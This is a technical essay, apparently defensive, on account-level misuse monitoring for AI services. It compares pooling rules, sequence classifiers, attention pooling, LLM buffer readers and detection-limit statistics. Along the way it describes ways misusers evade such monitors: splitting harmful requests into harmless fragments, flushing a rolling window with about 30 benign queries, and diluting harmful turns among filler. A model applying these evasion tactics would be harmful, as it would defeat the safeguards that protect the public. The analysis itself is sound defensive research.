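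Those parts could harm innocent users. A conversation whose score stays constant for three turns meets the condition for the trend penalty, even if every message has the lowest rating. Permanent refusal also makes errors accumulate, as they do with the maximum. If the system had a 1% chance of wrongly refusing each of an innocent user's messages, independently, it would lock 18% of 20-turn conversations.

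## Learned classifiers that read the sequence or a selection from it

Every rule so far fixes its arithmetic in advance. A provider can instead train a model on examples of misusing and innocent accounts, so that training determines which messages count and how they combine. There are three main designs:

- A sequence model receives the messages in order, each as a score or a short list of features, and updates a compact memory after every one.
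- Attention pooling gives each message a learned weight and takes the weighted average.
- A buffer-plus-reader monitor keeps the most suspicious messages in a buffer and has a language model read them together.

Learned classifiers can use information that the fixed rules discard. Suppose one user's messages score 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and another user's have the same scores in reverse. The maximum, percentile, average, top-k sum and count are the same for both. A decayed sum is higher for the first user, but only because it gives recent messages more weight. A sequence model can learn that a steady rise in scores, or a request repeated straight after a refusal, is a warning sign. Attention pooling ignores order, but it can use the meaning of the messages instead of their scores. A language model that reads the text can detect that two harmless-looking requests serve one harmful purpose.

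### Sequence models

A common sequence model is the gated recurrent unit, or GRU. Its memory is a list of numbers, h. When message t arrives, the GRU uses the message's features and the old memory to compute a candidate memory c_t and a gate z_t between 0 and 1. It then mixes the old memory with the candidate:

h_t = (1 − z_t) × h_(t−1) + z_t × c_t.

A final layer turns h_t into a probability of misuse. The factor 1 − z_t works like the decay factor in a decayed sum, except that the model sets it separately for each message. To ignore benign filler, the model must learn to keep the gate almost shut for benign messages and open it for suspicious ones. In a long history, small differences in how far the gate opens for benign messages matter a great deal. If each benign message replaces 0.1% of the memory, 37% of the trace left by a harmful message survives 1,000 of them, but almost none survives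 if each replaces 1%.

Training doesn't always produce such gates. In *Why and when should you pool?*, Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent models to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then repeated the training with unrelated Wikipedia sentences around each review, which made up two-thirds of the text. The models were LSTMs, which are similar to GRUs, and read the text in both directions. The table shows accuracy with 10,000 training examples, where guessing would give 50%.

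| How the model summarises the text | Review alone | Filler on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Final memory only | 86.6% | 50.3% |
| Average of the memory at every word | 87.1% | 84.1% |
| Maximum over every word | 87.8% | 86.0% |
| Attention pooling | 89.0% | 86.7% |

The model that relied on its final memory learned nothing useful from the padded reviews. In training, the error signal must travel back through every word between the end of the text and the review, and it had almost vanished by the middle. When the filler was on one side only, accuracy recovered to 85.9%, because one of the two reading directions ended at the review. Pooling gives the error signal a direct route to each word. A provider that trains a recurrent model on account histories should therefore pool the model's memory over all messages. The experiment is weak evidence about extreme dilution, though, because it used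 only two words of filler for each word of review.

### CRA-Net

Mishra and colleagues, who defined conversational risk accumulation, built a sequence model called CRA-Net to detect it. It is a GRU with a reported 52,000 parameters, tiny by the standards of language models. It never sees the text. For each turn it receives eight numbers:

- how far the conversation has drifted from its opening topic, measured by comparing embeddings;
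- how much sensitive information the replies have disclosed about people, organisations and places;
- whether refusals have become rarer over recent turns;
- the length of the reply, the turn number, the number of newly mentioned entities, the probability that the reply is a refusal, and the score from an existing moderation filter.

The message score is therefore only one of eight inputs. Training gives every turn the label of its whole session and weights later turns more heavily, because the evidence should have built up by then. A second output predicts the session's length from the GRU's memory, and training adjusts the memory to make that prediction fail, which is meant to stop the model from using length as a shortcut. A variant, CRA-Net DA, applies the same technique to the type of misuse, to discourage the model from memorising what each type looks like.

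CRA-Net produces a probability after every turn and uses the highest one as the session's score. Noise therefore accumulates over a session's turns, as it does with the maximum rule. The benchmark can't be used to measure how much this matters, because all its sessions have eight user turns.

On the original benchmark, CRA-Net reached an AUC of 0.993. A fixed weighted average of the first three inputs, again taking the highest value over the session, reached only 0.598. A second neural network, which received the highest value of each feature and no information about order, reached 0.787. After a language model paraphrased the templates behind the sessions, CRA-Net fell to 0.829, while the network without order information scored 0.799. Much of CRA-Net's original lead over that network had evidently come from repeated wording that left recognisable patterns in the features. CRA-Net DA scored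 0.919 on both versions, which is better evidence for learning from the sequence than CRA-Net's original lead.

The researchers also tested the models on 972 sessions that they describe as human-written, after training CRA-Net only on synthetic ones. Of these 972 sessions, 750 were attacks from a collection of conversations that escalate gradually, and 222 were benign sessions from ShareGPT, a collection of ordinary chats. All had three user turns, so the models couldn't use the number of turns to identify attacks. The comparison included Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) and Llama Guard 3 (1 billion), two ready-made safety classifiers that read the whole transcript.

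| Method | AUC on the human-written sessions |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.997 |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.929 |
| CRA-Net | 0.919 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.695 |
| Network without order | 0.491 |
| Fixed weighted average | 0.063 |

The last row is a reason to doubt the others. With an AUC of 0.063, the fixed average ranked nearly every benign chat above nearly every attack. Reversing its ranking would give an AUC of 0.937, higher than CRA-Net's 0.919. Mishra and colleagues found the same reversal in an earlier test and explained that the drift signal responds to variety in topics, which is common in ordinary chats. The attacks and benign chats come from different collections, which probably also differ in style and in the length of replies, one of CRA-Net's inputs. CRA-Net's AUC may therefore partly measure how well it separates the two collections.

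The threshold chosen on synthetic sessions also transferred badly. With it, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks and flagged 1.8% of the benign chats. Catching 90% of the attacks would have meant flagging 16.2% of the benign chats. The paper gives Qwen3Guard a false positive rate of 100% at 90% recall, but that can't be right for a classifier with an AUC of 0.997. If it had to flag every benign chat to reach 90% recall, its AUC could be at most 0.9.

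### Misuse that the model has not seen

CRA-Net's ability to ignore filler depends on what it was trained on. Mishra and colleagues extended the paraphrased benchmark to 2,000 sessions and five types of misuse. One type, the study's closest test of dilution, places a harmful request in the middle of long, unrelated, benign turns. They trained CRA-Net on all five types, then on four at a time, testing it each time on the type left out.

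| Type of misuse | AUC when training included it | AUC when training left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request among benign filler | 0.974 | 0.636 |
| Request split into fragments | 0.905 | 0.339 |
| Gradual wearing down of refusals | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Collection of personal details | 0.971 | 0.418 |
| Harmful requests inside a role-play | 0.864 | 0.745 |

An AUC below 0.5 is worse than random guessing. The model handled the wearing down of refusals without training on it, since a fall in refusals is one of its inputs. It failed on personal details because the benign sessions asked about famous historical figures, while the harmful ones concerned fictional targets. The name-extraction software found more names in the benign sessions, so a signal meant to indicate danger was stronger in those sessions.

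Training on more types of misuse helps. The average AUC on an unseen type was 0.384 after training on two types and 0.628 after training on four. CRA-Net DA reached 0.647 with four. That is still far too low for enforcement, and the researchers say they don't claim that CRA-Net works across types of misuse. A maximum or a top-k sum can also miss a new type if the message scorer gives it low scores, but neither rule learns from training data what an attack should look like.

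Ordinary traffic also differs from such a model's training data. After training on the larger benchmark, CRA-Net flagged 80% of 1,000 ShareGPT conversations at its original threshold. At a threshold that allowed at most 1% false positives on those conversations, it caught 64% of the attacks in the benchmark, while CRA-Net DA reportedly caught all of them. The figure for CRA-Net DA is doubtful, because the paper lists its recall as 90% at a threshold of 0.476 and 100% at 0.492, and raising a threshold can't raise recall on the same sessions. The 90% may be the target from an earlier step, not a measurement.

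### Attention pooling

Providers often know that an account was involved in misuse without knowing which of its messages were harmful. Training a classifier on such account-level labels is a form of multiple-instance learning, in which the training data are "bags" of items and only the bags have labels. Here, each account is a bag and its messages are the items. In the standard version, a bag is positive if at least one of its items is positive. Medical images pose the same problem when a pathologist marks a whole slide as malignant but not the patches that contain the tumour.

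*Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) proposed a method that learns how much weight to give each item. For an account with n messages, it works as follows.

1. A neural network turns each message into a vector h_i, a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. A smaller network computes the message's importance, e_i = w · tanh(V h_i), where training sets the vector w and the matrix V.
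3. The importances become positive weights that add up to 1: a_i = exp(e_i) / (exp(e_1) + … + exp(e_n)).
4. The account's vector is the weighted average z = a_1 h_1 + … + a_n h_n.
5. A final classifier turns z into a probability of misuse.

Training can shrink the weights of messages about recipes and homework until they hardly affect z, but the formula limits how small those weights can get. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, e_i can't exceed the sum of the absolute values in w. If that sum is 5, the heaviest message can have at most e^10, or about 22,000, times the weight of the lightest. Three messages with that advantage over the rest would have 98.5% of the weight in a history of 1,000 messages, but only 6% in a history of a million. Training can raise the limit by enlarging w, and *A deep multiple instance learning approach based on coarse labels* (2025), a paper on mapping land cover,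 replaces tanh with a function that has no upper limit. It also learns a separate set of weights for each class. A provider could do the same for each category of misuse, since the messages that matter for fraud differ from those that matter for malware.

When weights are so uneven that one suspicious message can outweigh 20,000 benign ones, a benign message that the network mistakes for suspicious can outweigh them too. Noise therefore accumulates much as it does when taking the maximum score.

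Attention pooling may also fail to combine evidence from different messages, depending on what follows the average. In Ilse and colleagues' experiments, the pooling sits directly before the model's last layer. If that layer computes the log-odds of misuse as c · z + b, then because the weights add up to 1,

c · z + b = a_1 (c · h_1 + b) + … + a_n (c · h_n + b).

The account's log-odds are a weighted average of the log-odds each message would get by itself, so Corll's ceiling applies and the account can't score higher than its most suspicious message. To learn that two topics are harmful only in combination, the model needs at least one more layer after the average. A message's weight can also depend on the other messages. Maini and colleagues tested a version in which each word's weight depends on the most prominent features of the whole text, and it gave the best accuracy in about 80% of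 their comparisons.

### Five ways to pool scores

A provider can apply learned weights to finished message scores as well as to vectors. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) compares this approach, called attention, with four fixed ones for detecting sounds in recordings. All five can be written as a weighted average of the scores. The next table applies them to the earlier example of three harmful messages at 0.9 among benign ones at 0.02. An innocent account scores 0.02 under all five. For attention, the table assumes that a harmful message gets 100 times the weight of a benign one.

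| Pooling function | Weight of a message with score s | 10 messages | 100 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Exponential softmax | e^s | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Linear softmax | s | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Attention | learned | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Maximum | 1 for the highest, 0 for the rest | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The exponential softmax barely improves on the average, because for scores between 0 and 1 no weight can be more than 2.7 times another. The linear softmax uses each score as its own weight, so here a harmful message counts 45 times as much as a benign one, and the weights don't have to be trained. *Power pooling* (2020) later proposed a function that adapts to each kind of sound.

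Wang and colleagues trained a network with each of the five functions on about 50,000 ten-second recordings. The labels listed the sounds in a recording but not when they occurred. Deciding whether a recording contains a sound corresponds to judging an account. On this task, four functions had F1 scores between 48.5% and 50.0%, and the maximum had 45.3%. The five functions were even closer on a set of two million recordings. Locating the sound within the recording corresponds to showing a reviewer the harmful messages, and the choice of function mattered more for this task. The linear softmax had the highest F1 at 43.7%, compared with 40.1% for attention and 35.4% for the maximum.

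Attention did poorly at locating sounds because training can lower a recording's score without lowering the scores of individual moments. If a recording contains no bus but some moments score high for "bus", training can either reduce those scores or leave them high and shift the weight to lower-scoring moments. In one recording of a bicycle, the attention network shifted the weight, so its overall answer was right but several moments still scored above the threshold for a bus.

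The same could happen with a security researcher whose account is labeled "innocent". The model may learn to give the researcher's alarming messages little weight without learning that they are benign. A reviewer who looked at the message scores would see apparent misuse, and one who followed the weights would read irrelevant messages. Worse, the model might also give low weights to a misuser's messages if they resemble the researcher's.

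The training labels can be biased, because a provider's known misusers are mostly the ones its existing rules caught. Misusers whom those rules missed are labeled as innocent, and a model trained on those labels may learn to miss them too. Random audits of unflagged accounts would help, but misuse is so rare that reviewers would have to check many accounts to find a few cases.

### A language model that reads a buffer

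Weights and features can't fully replace reading the messages. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which people used language models at each step of fraudulent job applications. A request for help with a cover letter or an interview answer looks ordinary, and only the requests together suggest a false identity. The paper is a later version of *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, and its test suite is called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses.

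The researchers first measured how well a classifier can judge single prompts from split-up attacks. They split questions that leading models refuse into harmless-looking parts, and did the same with sensitive questions that those models readily answer. The classifier had to tell which kind of question each part came from. This is harder than telling attacks from prompts on unrelated subjects, such as recipes, because the benign prompts here concern subjects related to the attacks. Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) had an AUC of 0.60. Fine-tuning it on a fifth of the prompts, from the same attack method, raised its AUC to 0.76. On jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of its restrictions, fine-tuning raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.89.

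They then ran the test mentioned earlier on user histories of 10 to 400 queries. The monitor limited to recent queries had a rolling window of about 30. It worked when half the queries were harmful. But if one query in 100 is harmful, a window of 30 has a 74% chance of containing none, and a user can push any harmful queries out of the window by sending 30 benign ones.

The monitor that kept the most suspicious queries used a buffer instead.

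1. The fine-tuned Llama Guard scores each prompt by itself.
2. The monitor keeps the 30 highest-scoring prompts from the user's whole history.
3. When a new query arrives, a language model reads the buffer, ordered from most to least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or benign.
4. If the label is harmful, the provider refuses the user's later requests.

Benign queries can't push a harmful prompt out of the buffer unless they score higher. With the fine-tuned Llama Guard reading the buffer, AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model gained more, presumably because it is better at connecting several prompts. The starting value of 0.76 is also the fine-tuned classifier's AUC on single prompts, so the comparison seems to be with judging prompts one at a time. The improvement over the rolling window may be different.

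Large amounts of benign traffic still raised the false positive rate considerably for every classifier tested, but an appendix reports that the buffer "dramatically outperforms" single-prompt classification when harmful prompts are rare. At 90% recall, the single-prompt classifier's precision drops from 15.6% when one prompt in ten is harmful to 1.5% when one in 100 is. Those figures imply false positive rates of about 54% and 60%, so the classifier performs almost as well as before, and its precision drops mainly because fewer prompts are harmful. The buffer's precision is the share of flagged users who are misusers, and misusers need not become rarer when their harmful prompts become rarer.

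In the same comparison, the buffer's precision stays between 13% and 19% even when only one prompt in 4,000 is harmful. At that rate, more than 90% of misusers would have sent no harmful prompt in a history of at most 400 queries, so a monitor could reach 90% recall only by flagging nearly everybody. Unless the researchers used longer histories here, these figures don't show how well the buffer finds rare misuse, and the AUC values are better evidence.

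### Why the buffer inherits the scorer's blind spots

A classifier that reads a selection can judge only the messages the scorer picks. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that their design assumes harmful prompts usually look more suspicious on their own than most benign ones. Attacks that split a harmful task into harmless-looking prompts are designed to violate that assumption.

Suppose, as a simple model, that harmful and benign scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and that a user sends only a few harmful prompts. The table shows how the share of those prompts that reach a buffer of 30 varies across three scorers.

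| Prompts in history | Scorer with AUC 0.60 | Scorer with AUC 0.76 | Scorer with AUC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% | 68% | 96% |
| 400 | 14% | 33% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 19% | 67% |
| 10,000 | under 1% | 4% | 34% |

With the fine-tuned scorer and a history of 400, about two-thirds of the harmful prompts do not reach the reader. An attack in four parts would have a 20% chance of having no parts in the buffer and about a 1% chance of having all four there. A better scorer, a larger buffer or a different selection method can recover the missing parts, but a better reader can't. The 2026 online monitor of Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, for example, also gathers requests that resemble the new one, although a top-k sum of suspiciousness scores triggers the closer look.

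Conversely, a busy innocent user could look dangerous. If a novelist has sent 10,000 prompts, the buffer contains only the 30 most alarming, and these could be misleading to a reader with no information about the rest. The provider could include the total number of prompts and a random sample of them. It could also add dates, because sorting by suspicion removes the order of events and so hides any escalation.

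### Running costs and explanations

The GRU in CRA-Net takes about 0.2 milliseconds to process an eight-turn session, but computing its inputs takes much longer. On a laptop-class processor, computing the drift, disclosure and refusal signals for a new turn took 73 milliseconds in an eight-turn session and 1,743 milliseconds in a 128-turn session, because the software reprocessed the whole conversation each time. Llama Guard 3 read an entire eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds. Mishra and colleagues say Qwen3Guard takes about 1.2 seconds per session, but their table of timings has no measurement for it. A provider could avoid the reprocessing by updating the signals step by step. Otherwise, CRA-Net has little speed advantage over a small safety classifier that reads the text.

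Language models that read whole sessions can also be inexpensive. The GPT-4o-mini judge that ranked every session in the benchmark correctly cost about $300 per million sessions. Its delay of one to three seconds matters if the provider wants to block a reply, but not if it reviews accounts overnight. Sending customers' conversations to another company is a more serious obstacle, but a provider with its own models can avoid it.

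A buffer limits the reader to 30 prompts, so the compute needed for each reading stays roughly constant as the history grows. As with a top-k sum, new benign prompts enter the buffer less often over time: the 401st has a 7.5% chance and the 10,001st a 0.3% chance. When the buffer hasn't changed, the provider can reuse the previous verdict, which it can't do with a rolling window because the window changes with every query.

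Reviewers need to know why a model flagged an account, and customers may appeal. With a buffer, the reviewer can read the same 30 prompts as the language model, preferably with some of the surrounding conversation, and form an independent opinion. The model can also write out its reasons, but these may not be what determined its label. Attention weights point to particular messages, and Ilse and colleagues present this as a main advantage of their method. Given the bicycle example, a reviewer should treat the weights as a suggestion about where to start reading.

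For CRA-Net, Mishra and colleagues propose a "decision certificate", a structured record that lists the signals that contributed most and summarises the relevant parts of the conversation. It leaves out thresholds and exact definitions that would help someone evade the monitor. The record can be only as accurate as the signals, and the refusal signal comes from a list of keywords that matched Llama Guard 3's labels on only 11.5% of 200 turns. Some disagreement is expected, because Llama Guard classifies safety rather than refusals. But a reviewer who reads that the model's refusals had been declining should check the transcript before closing the account.

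## Choosing a rule by how rare and how strong the harmful messages are

A learned classifier needs many labelled examples of misuse. A provider without them has to choose a fixed rule, and the best rule depends mainly on how many of an account's messages are harmful and how far they score above benign ones.

### The same accounts under three rules

In this example, benign scores follow a normal distribution, and every score is expressed in standard deviations above the benign average. A misuser sends five harmful messages that score 3 on average, with the same spread as benign ones, and the rest of the account's messages are benign. All scores are independent. For each rule and each number of messages n, the provider sets the threshold that flags 1% of innocent accounts. The recall figures below are calculated, not measured on a real system.

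| Messages in account | Mean | Maximum | At least three above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 96% | over 99% |
| 100 | 20% | 74% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 43% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 19% | 14% |

The column for the mean is the easiest to check. The sum of n innocent scores has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of √n, so a threshold of 2.326 × √n on the sum flags 1% of innocent accounts. The five harmful messages raise the sum by 5 × 3 = 15. Recall is therefore

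Φ(15/√n − 2.326),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. This gives Φ(2.42) = 99% for 10 messages, Φ(−0.83) = 20% for 100 and Φ(−1.85) = 3% for 1,000.

The mean beats the maximum until the account reaches about 15 messages, at which point a third of them are harmful. In longer accounts the maximum does better, because the noise in the sum grows much faster than the threshold for the maximum, which is only 4.26 at 1,000 messages.

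The count rule outperforms the maximum up to about 700 messages because its message threshold is lower. For an account with 100 messages, that threshold is 2.62, and each harmful message has a 65% chance of passing it, so three of the five usually do. At 1,000 messages, the threshold is 3.33 and the chance is 37%, so on average fewer than two of the five pass. The maximum is then more likely to flag the account because it requires only one harmful message to pass its threshold of 4.26, even though each has only a 10% chance of doing so.

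### The same volume with different kinds of misuse

The ranking changes again if the number of messages stays at 1,000 and the misuse varies. The thresholds are the same as before.

| Harmful messages among 1,000 | Average harmful score | Mean | Maximum | At least three above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2% | 96% | 7% |
| 5 | 3 | 3% | 43% | 41% |
| 30 | 2 | 33% | 31% | 63% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 80% | 2% | 5% |

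Each rule does badly on some patterns of misuse. The maximum catches a single blatant request but misses 200 faintly suspicious ones, and the mean does the reverse. Neither does well on 30 moderately suspicious messages, where the count rule catches about twice as many misusers as either of them.

Raising the required count to ten messages above a threshold of 2.64 increases recall in that case from 63% to about 77%. But the same rule finds only about 17% of the misusers who send five messages whose scores average 3.

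### How rare and weak misuse can be before no rule finds it

Statisticians have studied this problem in a general form, in which a few unusual values sit among many ordinary ones. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, assume n independent scores. In an innocent account, every score comes from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a misuser's account, a share ε of the scores comes from a normal distribution with a higher average, μ, and the same spread. To study large n, they write

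ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r ln n).

A larger β means rarer harmful messages and a larger r means stronger ones. Earlier work by the statistician Yuri Ingster had shown that detection is possible only if r exceeds a boundary, ρ*(β):

- for β between 1/2 and 3/4, ρ*(β) = β − 1/2;
- for β between 3/4 and 1, ρ*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))².

As n grows, the best test's false-alarm and miss rates both approach zero above the boundary, while no test does better than guessing below it.

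The boundary is easier to use when stated in terms of the expected number of harmful messages, k = εn. If k lies between the fourth root of n and the square root of n, detection requires

μ > √(ln(n/k²)).

If k is smaller than the fourth root, it requires

μ > √(2 ln n) − √(2 ln k).

The second condition holds when the highest harmful score exceeds the highest benign one. The highest of n benign scores lies near √(2 ln n), and the highest of k harmful scores lies near μ + √(2 ln k). The maximum rule needs this condition to hold however many harmful messages there are. It is therefore as good as any rule when k is below the fourth root of n, but other rules can detect weaker misuse when k is larger.

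For an account with 10,000 messages, the fourth root is 10 and the square root is 100. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) gives the boundary the other way round, as the greatest rarity still detectable at a given strength. The next table uses that form to calculate roughly how many of the 10,000 messages must be harmful for detection to be possible.

| Average harmful score | Needed by the best possible rule | Needed by the maximum |
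|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 226 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 49 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

Sums work when harmful messages are numerous. If there are k harmful messages, they raise the sum by kμ, against noise of √n, so the provider needs k well above √n unless the messages are very strong. Donoho and Jin prove a related result for Fisher's method, which combines tests by adding up a logarithm of each p-value. In their model, the method fails whenever β is above 1/2, meaning that k is of a smaller order than √n.

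*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) reaches similar boundaries for a broader class of problems, in which a measured outcome may depend on a few of many variables. In these problems, a sum of squares, which gives high scores more weight than a plain sum does, is essentially optimal when at least about √n of the n variables matter, and the maximum is optimal when at most about the fourth root of n do.

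In their comparison for a single strong signal, the sum of squares needs a strength of about n^(1/4) to detect it, while the maximum needs about √(2 ln n). With 10,000 messages, these are 10 and 4.3 standard deviations. The plain mean is far worse, because one message would have to score about 100 standard deviations above the benign average just to raise the sum by one standard deviation of the sum. In misuse monitoring, squaring also has the drawback that a message scoring far below average would count as suspicious.

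### Higher criticism

The higher criticism rule reaches the boundary without requiring the values of k or μ. Its name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told his students about a young psychologist who ran 250 significance tests and was pleased to find 11 significant at the 5% level, although chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed comparing the number of significant results with the number expected by chance. Donoho and Jin extended this by making the comparison at many significance levels and keeping the most extreme result.

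For an account, the calculation has three steps.

1. Convert each message score into a p-value, the probability that a benign message scores at least that high.
2. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest, so that p_(1) belongs to the most suspicious message.
3. Compute the highest value of √n × (i/n − p_(i)) / √(p_(i) × (1 − p_(i))), for i from 1 up to a fixed fraction of n, such as half.

The formula measures how many more messages fall below a cut-off than chance would produce, in standard deviations. Suppose an account has 1,000 messages:

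| Cut-off for the p-value | Expected if innocent | Observed | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 57 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 17 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 7 | 6.0 |

On these three cut-offs the account scores 6.0. Higher criticism is therefore a count rule applied at every message threshold and adjusted for the number of false alarms expected at each one. It also adjusts for the number of messages, so thresholds for light and heavy users differ much less than with a plain count.

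The more familiar Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which scientists use to limit the share of false discoveries, has the same boundary as the maximum in Donoho and Jin's model, so it falls short of the best possible one. The Berk–Jones statistic, which like higher criticism compares observed with expected counts, does reach the best possible boundary. *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) reports that Berk–Jones appears to perform better than higher criticism on samples of realistic size, although Donoho and Jin argue that higher criticism is more powerful in part of the range.

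The basic formula reacts too strongly to one extreme score. About 1% of innocent accounts with 1,000 messages have a message with a p-value of 0.00001 or less, and such a message alone gives the account a score of at least 9.9. A provider that wants a 1% false positive rate would have to set the threshold at about 10 and miss the account in the table. Donoho and Jin fix this by skipping p-values below 1/n when looking for the highest value. By their approximation, the 1% threshold for 1,000 messages is then about 4.2, which is low enough to flag the account.

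This makes the rule worse at finding a single blatant request, which now adds only one to the count. The method in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) has a similar problem. It gives each sentence of a document a p-value and combines the p-values with higher criticism to detect whether someone edited text that a language model wrote. Its version of the formula divides by √((i/n) × (1 − i/n)), so three harmful messages in a long history can add at most about 1.7 to the score, however extreme they are. That may be acceptable for a document with many edited sentences, but a provider that wants to catch rare, blatant misuse should also run the maximum.

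### Where the theory stops being reliable

The boundaries are more useful for ranking rules than for predicting recall, because they describe the limit as n grows and real accounts are far from that limit. According to the second-to-last table, two harmful messages with an average score of 3 should be enough for detection among 10,000. Yet even with five such messages, the maximum detects only 19% of misusers at a 1% false positive rate. In a more extreme example from Donoho and Jin, with r = 0.05 and β = 1/2, detection should be possible in theory. But even with ten billion observations, the expected excess at the best cut-off is 2.29 standard deviations, which is below the approximate threshold of 2.50.

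The ranking also depends on the shape of the benign scores. Donoho and Jin repeat the analysis for distributions with heavier tails than the normal distribution, including the Laplace, and find that the maximum never reaches the best possible detection boundary. With 10 harmful messages among 10,000 Laplace scores, the harmful scores must exceed benign ones by 6.9 times the distribution's scale parameter for the maximum to detect them, and by 4.6 times for higher criticism. Under the normal distribution, both methods require a gap of about 2.1 standard deviations. A classifier that gives most messages almost zero and a few innocent ones a very high score could similarly weaken the maximum.

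Higher criticism needs accurate p-values, which require a good estimate of how benign scores are distributed. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) points out that the standard method assumes this distribution is known. A provider can estimate it from past benign messages, but estimating a p-value of 0.00001 takes far more than 100,000 messages.

Dependence between messages is also a problem. The paper on edited text cites evidence that short-term dependence, such as that between neighbouring sentences, has little effect on the thresholds. Arias-Castro and colleagues also extend their results to weakly correlated variables. Neither result covers a user who pastes the same text into hundreds of messages. If the classifier gives that text a p-value of 0.001, ten copies in a history of 1,000 messages produce an excess of 9 standard deviations.

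As with the percentile and the mean, more traffic makes a false alarm more likely for users whose innocent messages score above average. If 10% of a novelist's messages score in the top 5% of benign traffic, the excess over the expected 5% is 2.3 standard deviations after 100 messages and 7.3 after 1,000. Comparing each user with others who do similar work would reduce these false alarms, but the provider would need to identify those groups reliably.

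### Comparisons from other screening fields

Other organisations that screen people or businesses also combine many scores into one. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Shomali, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) used phone-location data to look for massage businesses that illegally sell sex. A model scored each business weekly, using features such as when customers came and how long they stayed. The researchers ranked the businesses by their highest, average or lowest weekly score. In each round of testing, they hid about 170 businesses with matching adult advertisements among 16,000 businesses of unknown status.

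| Rule | AUC | Known illicit businesses in the top 1% | In the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.826 | 17.0% | 52.8% |
| Mean | 0.701 | 7.1% | 31.6% |
| Minimum | 0.527 | 1.4% | 12.3% |

Shomali and colleagues explain that the suspicious patterns come and go, so an average hides them. But in their data, 45% of the weeks from businesses linked to advertisements had an active advertisement. If scores are independent and normally distributed, the mean should do at least as well as the maximum at that share, unless the signs are very strong. Perhaps only a few of those weeks looked unusual. Correlation between weeks may also have weakened the mean, because a lawful business with late customers looks odd every week, and averaging its scores doesn't remove the error. The share of harmful messages is therefore not enough on its own for a provider to choose a rule.

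The result also provides little evidence about noise accumulation. The researchers kept only businesses with data for the whole study period, about 46 weeks each on average, so no business had many more chances than another to get a high score. The advantage of the maximum over the mean probably holds for accounts of similar size if their misuse is also intermittent.

Malik (2026), in *Do Transaction-Level and Actor-Level AML Queues Agree?*, tried four rules on Bitcoin data used to study money laundering. A classifier scored individual transactions, and each rule used those scores to rank addresses, which correspond to accounts here. The rules were noisy-OR, the maximum, a sum capped at 1, and the mean of the top five scores (or of all the scores if an address had fewer than five transactions).

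Malik compared the top 1% of each ranking with the top 1% from a second classifier that scored whole addresses, using Jaccard overlap (the number of addresses on both lists divided by the number on either). In one of the ten test periods, the overlap was 0.160 for noisy-OR and 0.631 for the top-five mean. In another, it was 0.136 for the capped sum and 0.681 for the top-five mean. In the first three periods, though, noisy-OR and the maximum had more overlap than the capped sum and the top-five mean.

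The comparison shows that the choice of rule can change which addresses an investigator sees, but it doesn't identify a best rule. A rule can agree with the second classifier because both are right or because both make the same mistakes, so their overlap doesn't measure recall.

The reported figures are also inconsistent. In the period with overlaps of 0.160 and 0.631, only 30% of the addresses on the noisy-OR list had more than one transaction. An address with one transaction gets the same score from all four rules, and the top-five mean can never exceed noisy-OR. At least 70% of the list should therefore stay the same when the rule changes. The overlap could then be at most about 0.40, unless many addresses tied at the cut-off, which Malik says did not happen.

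Most AI accounts also have far more messages than these addresses had transactions. The median address in the training data had one. With longer histories, the differences would be larger and some rules would stop working. For example, an innocent account reaches the cap of 1 after 50 messages that each score 0.02, so the capped sum can't distinguish it from a misuser.

### Running two rules at once

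A provider that doesn't know what pattern of misuse to expect can run two rules with different weaknesses and flag an account if either score crosses its threshold. If each rule flags at most 0.5% of innocent accounts, the two together flag at most 1%, whether or not their errors are correlated.

The mean and the maximum make a good pair. In the earlier example with 1,000 messages, each now needs a stricter threshold.

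| Harmful messages among 1,000 | Average harmful score | Better of the two at 1% | Both, at 0.5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 96% | 94% |
| 5 | 3 | 43% | 35% |
| 30 | 2 | 33% | 40% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 80% | 72% |

The pair catches at most eight percentage points fewer misusers than the better rule alone, and it avoids the cases where the wrong rule catches only 2% or 3% of them. With 30 harmful messages, the pair catches more than either rule alone because the two rules often catch different accounts. The count rule catches still more, at 63%, so a provider that expects this pattern should include a count.

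The split can be unequal. If the provider gives 0.9% to the maximum and 0.1% to the mean, recall is about 41% for the five stronger messages and 54% for the 200 weak ones. This split suits a provider that cares mostly about rare, serious requests but wants some protection against steady misuse.

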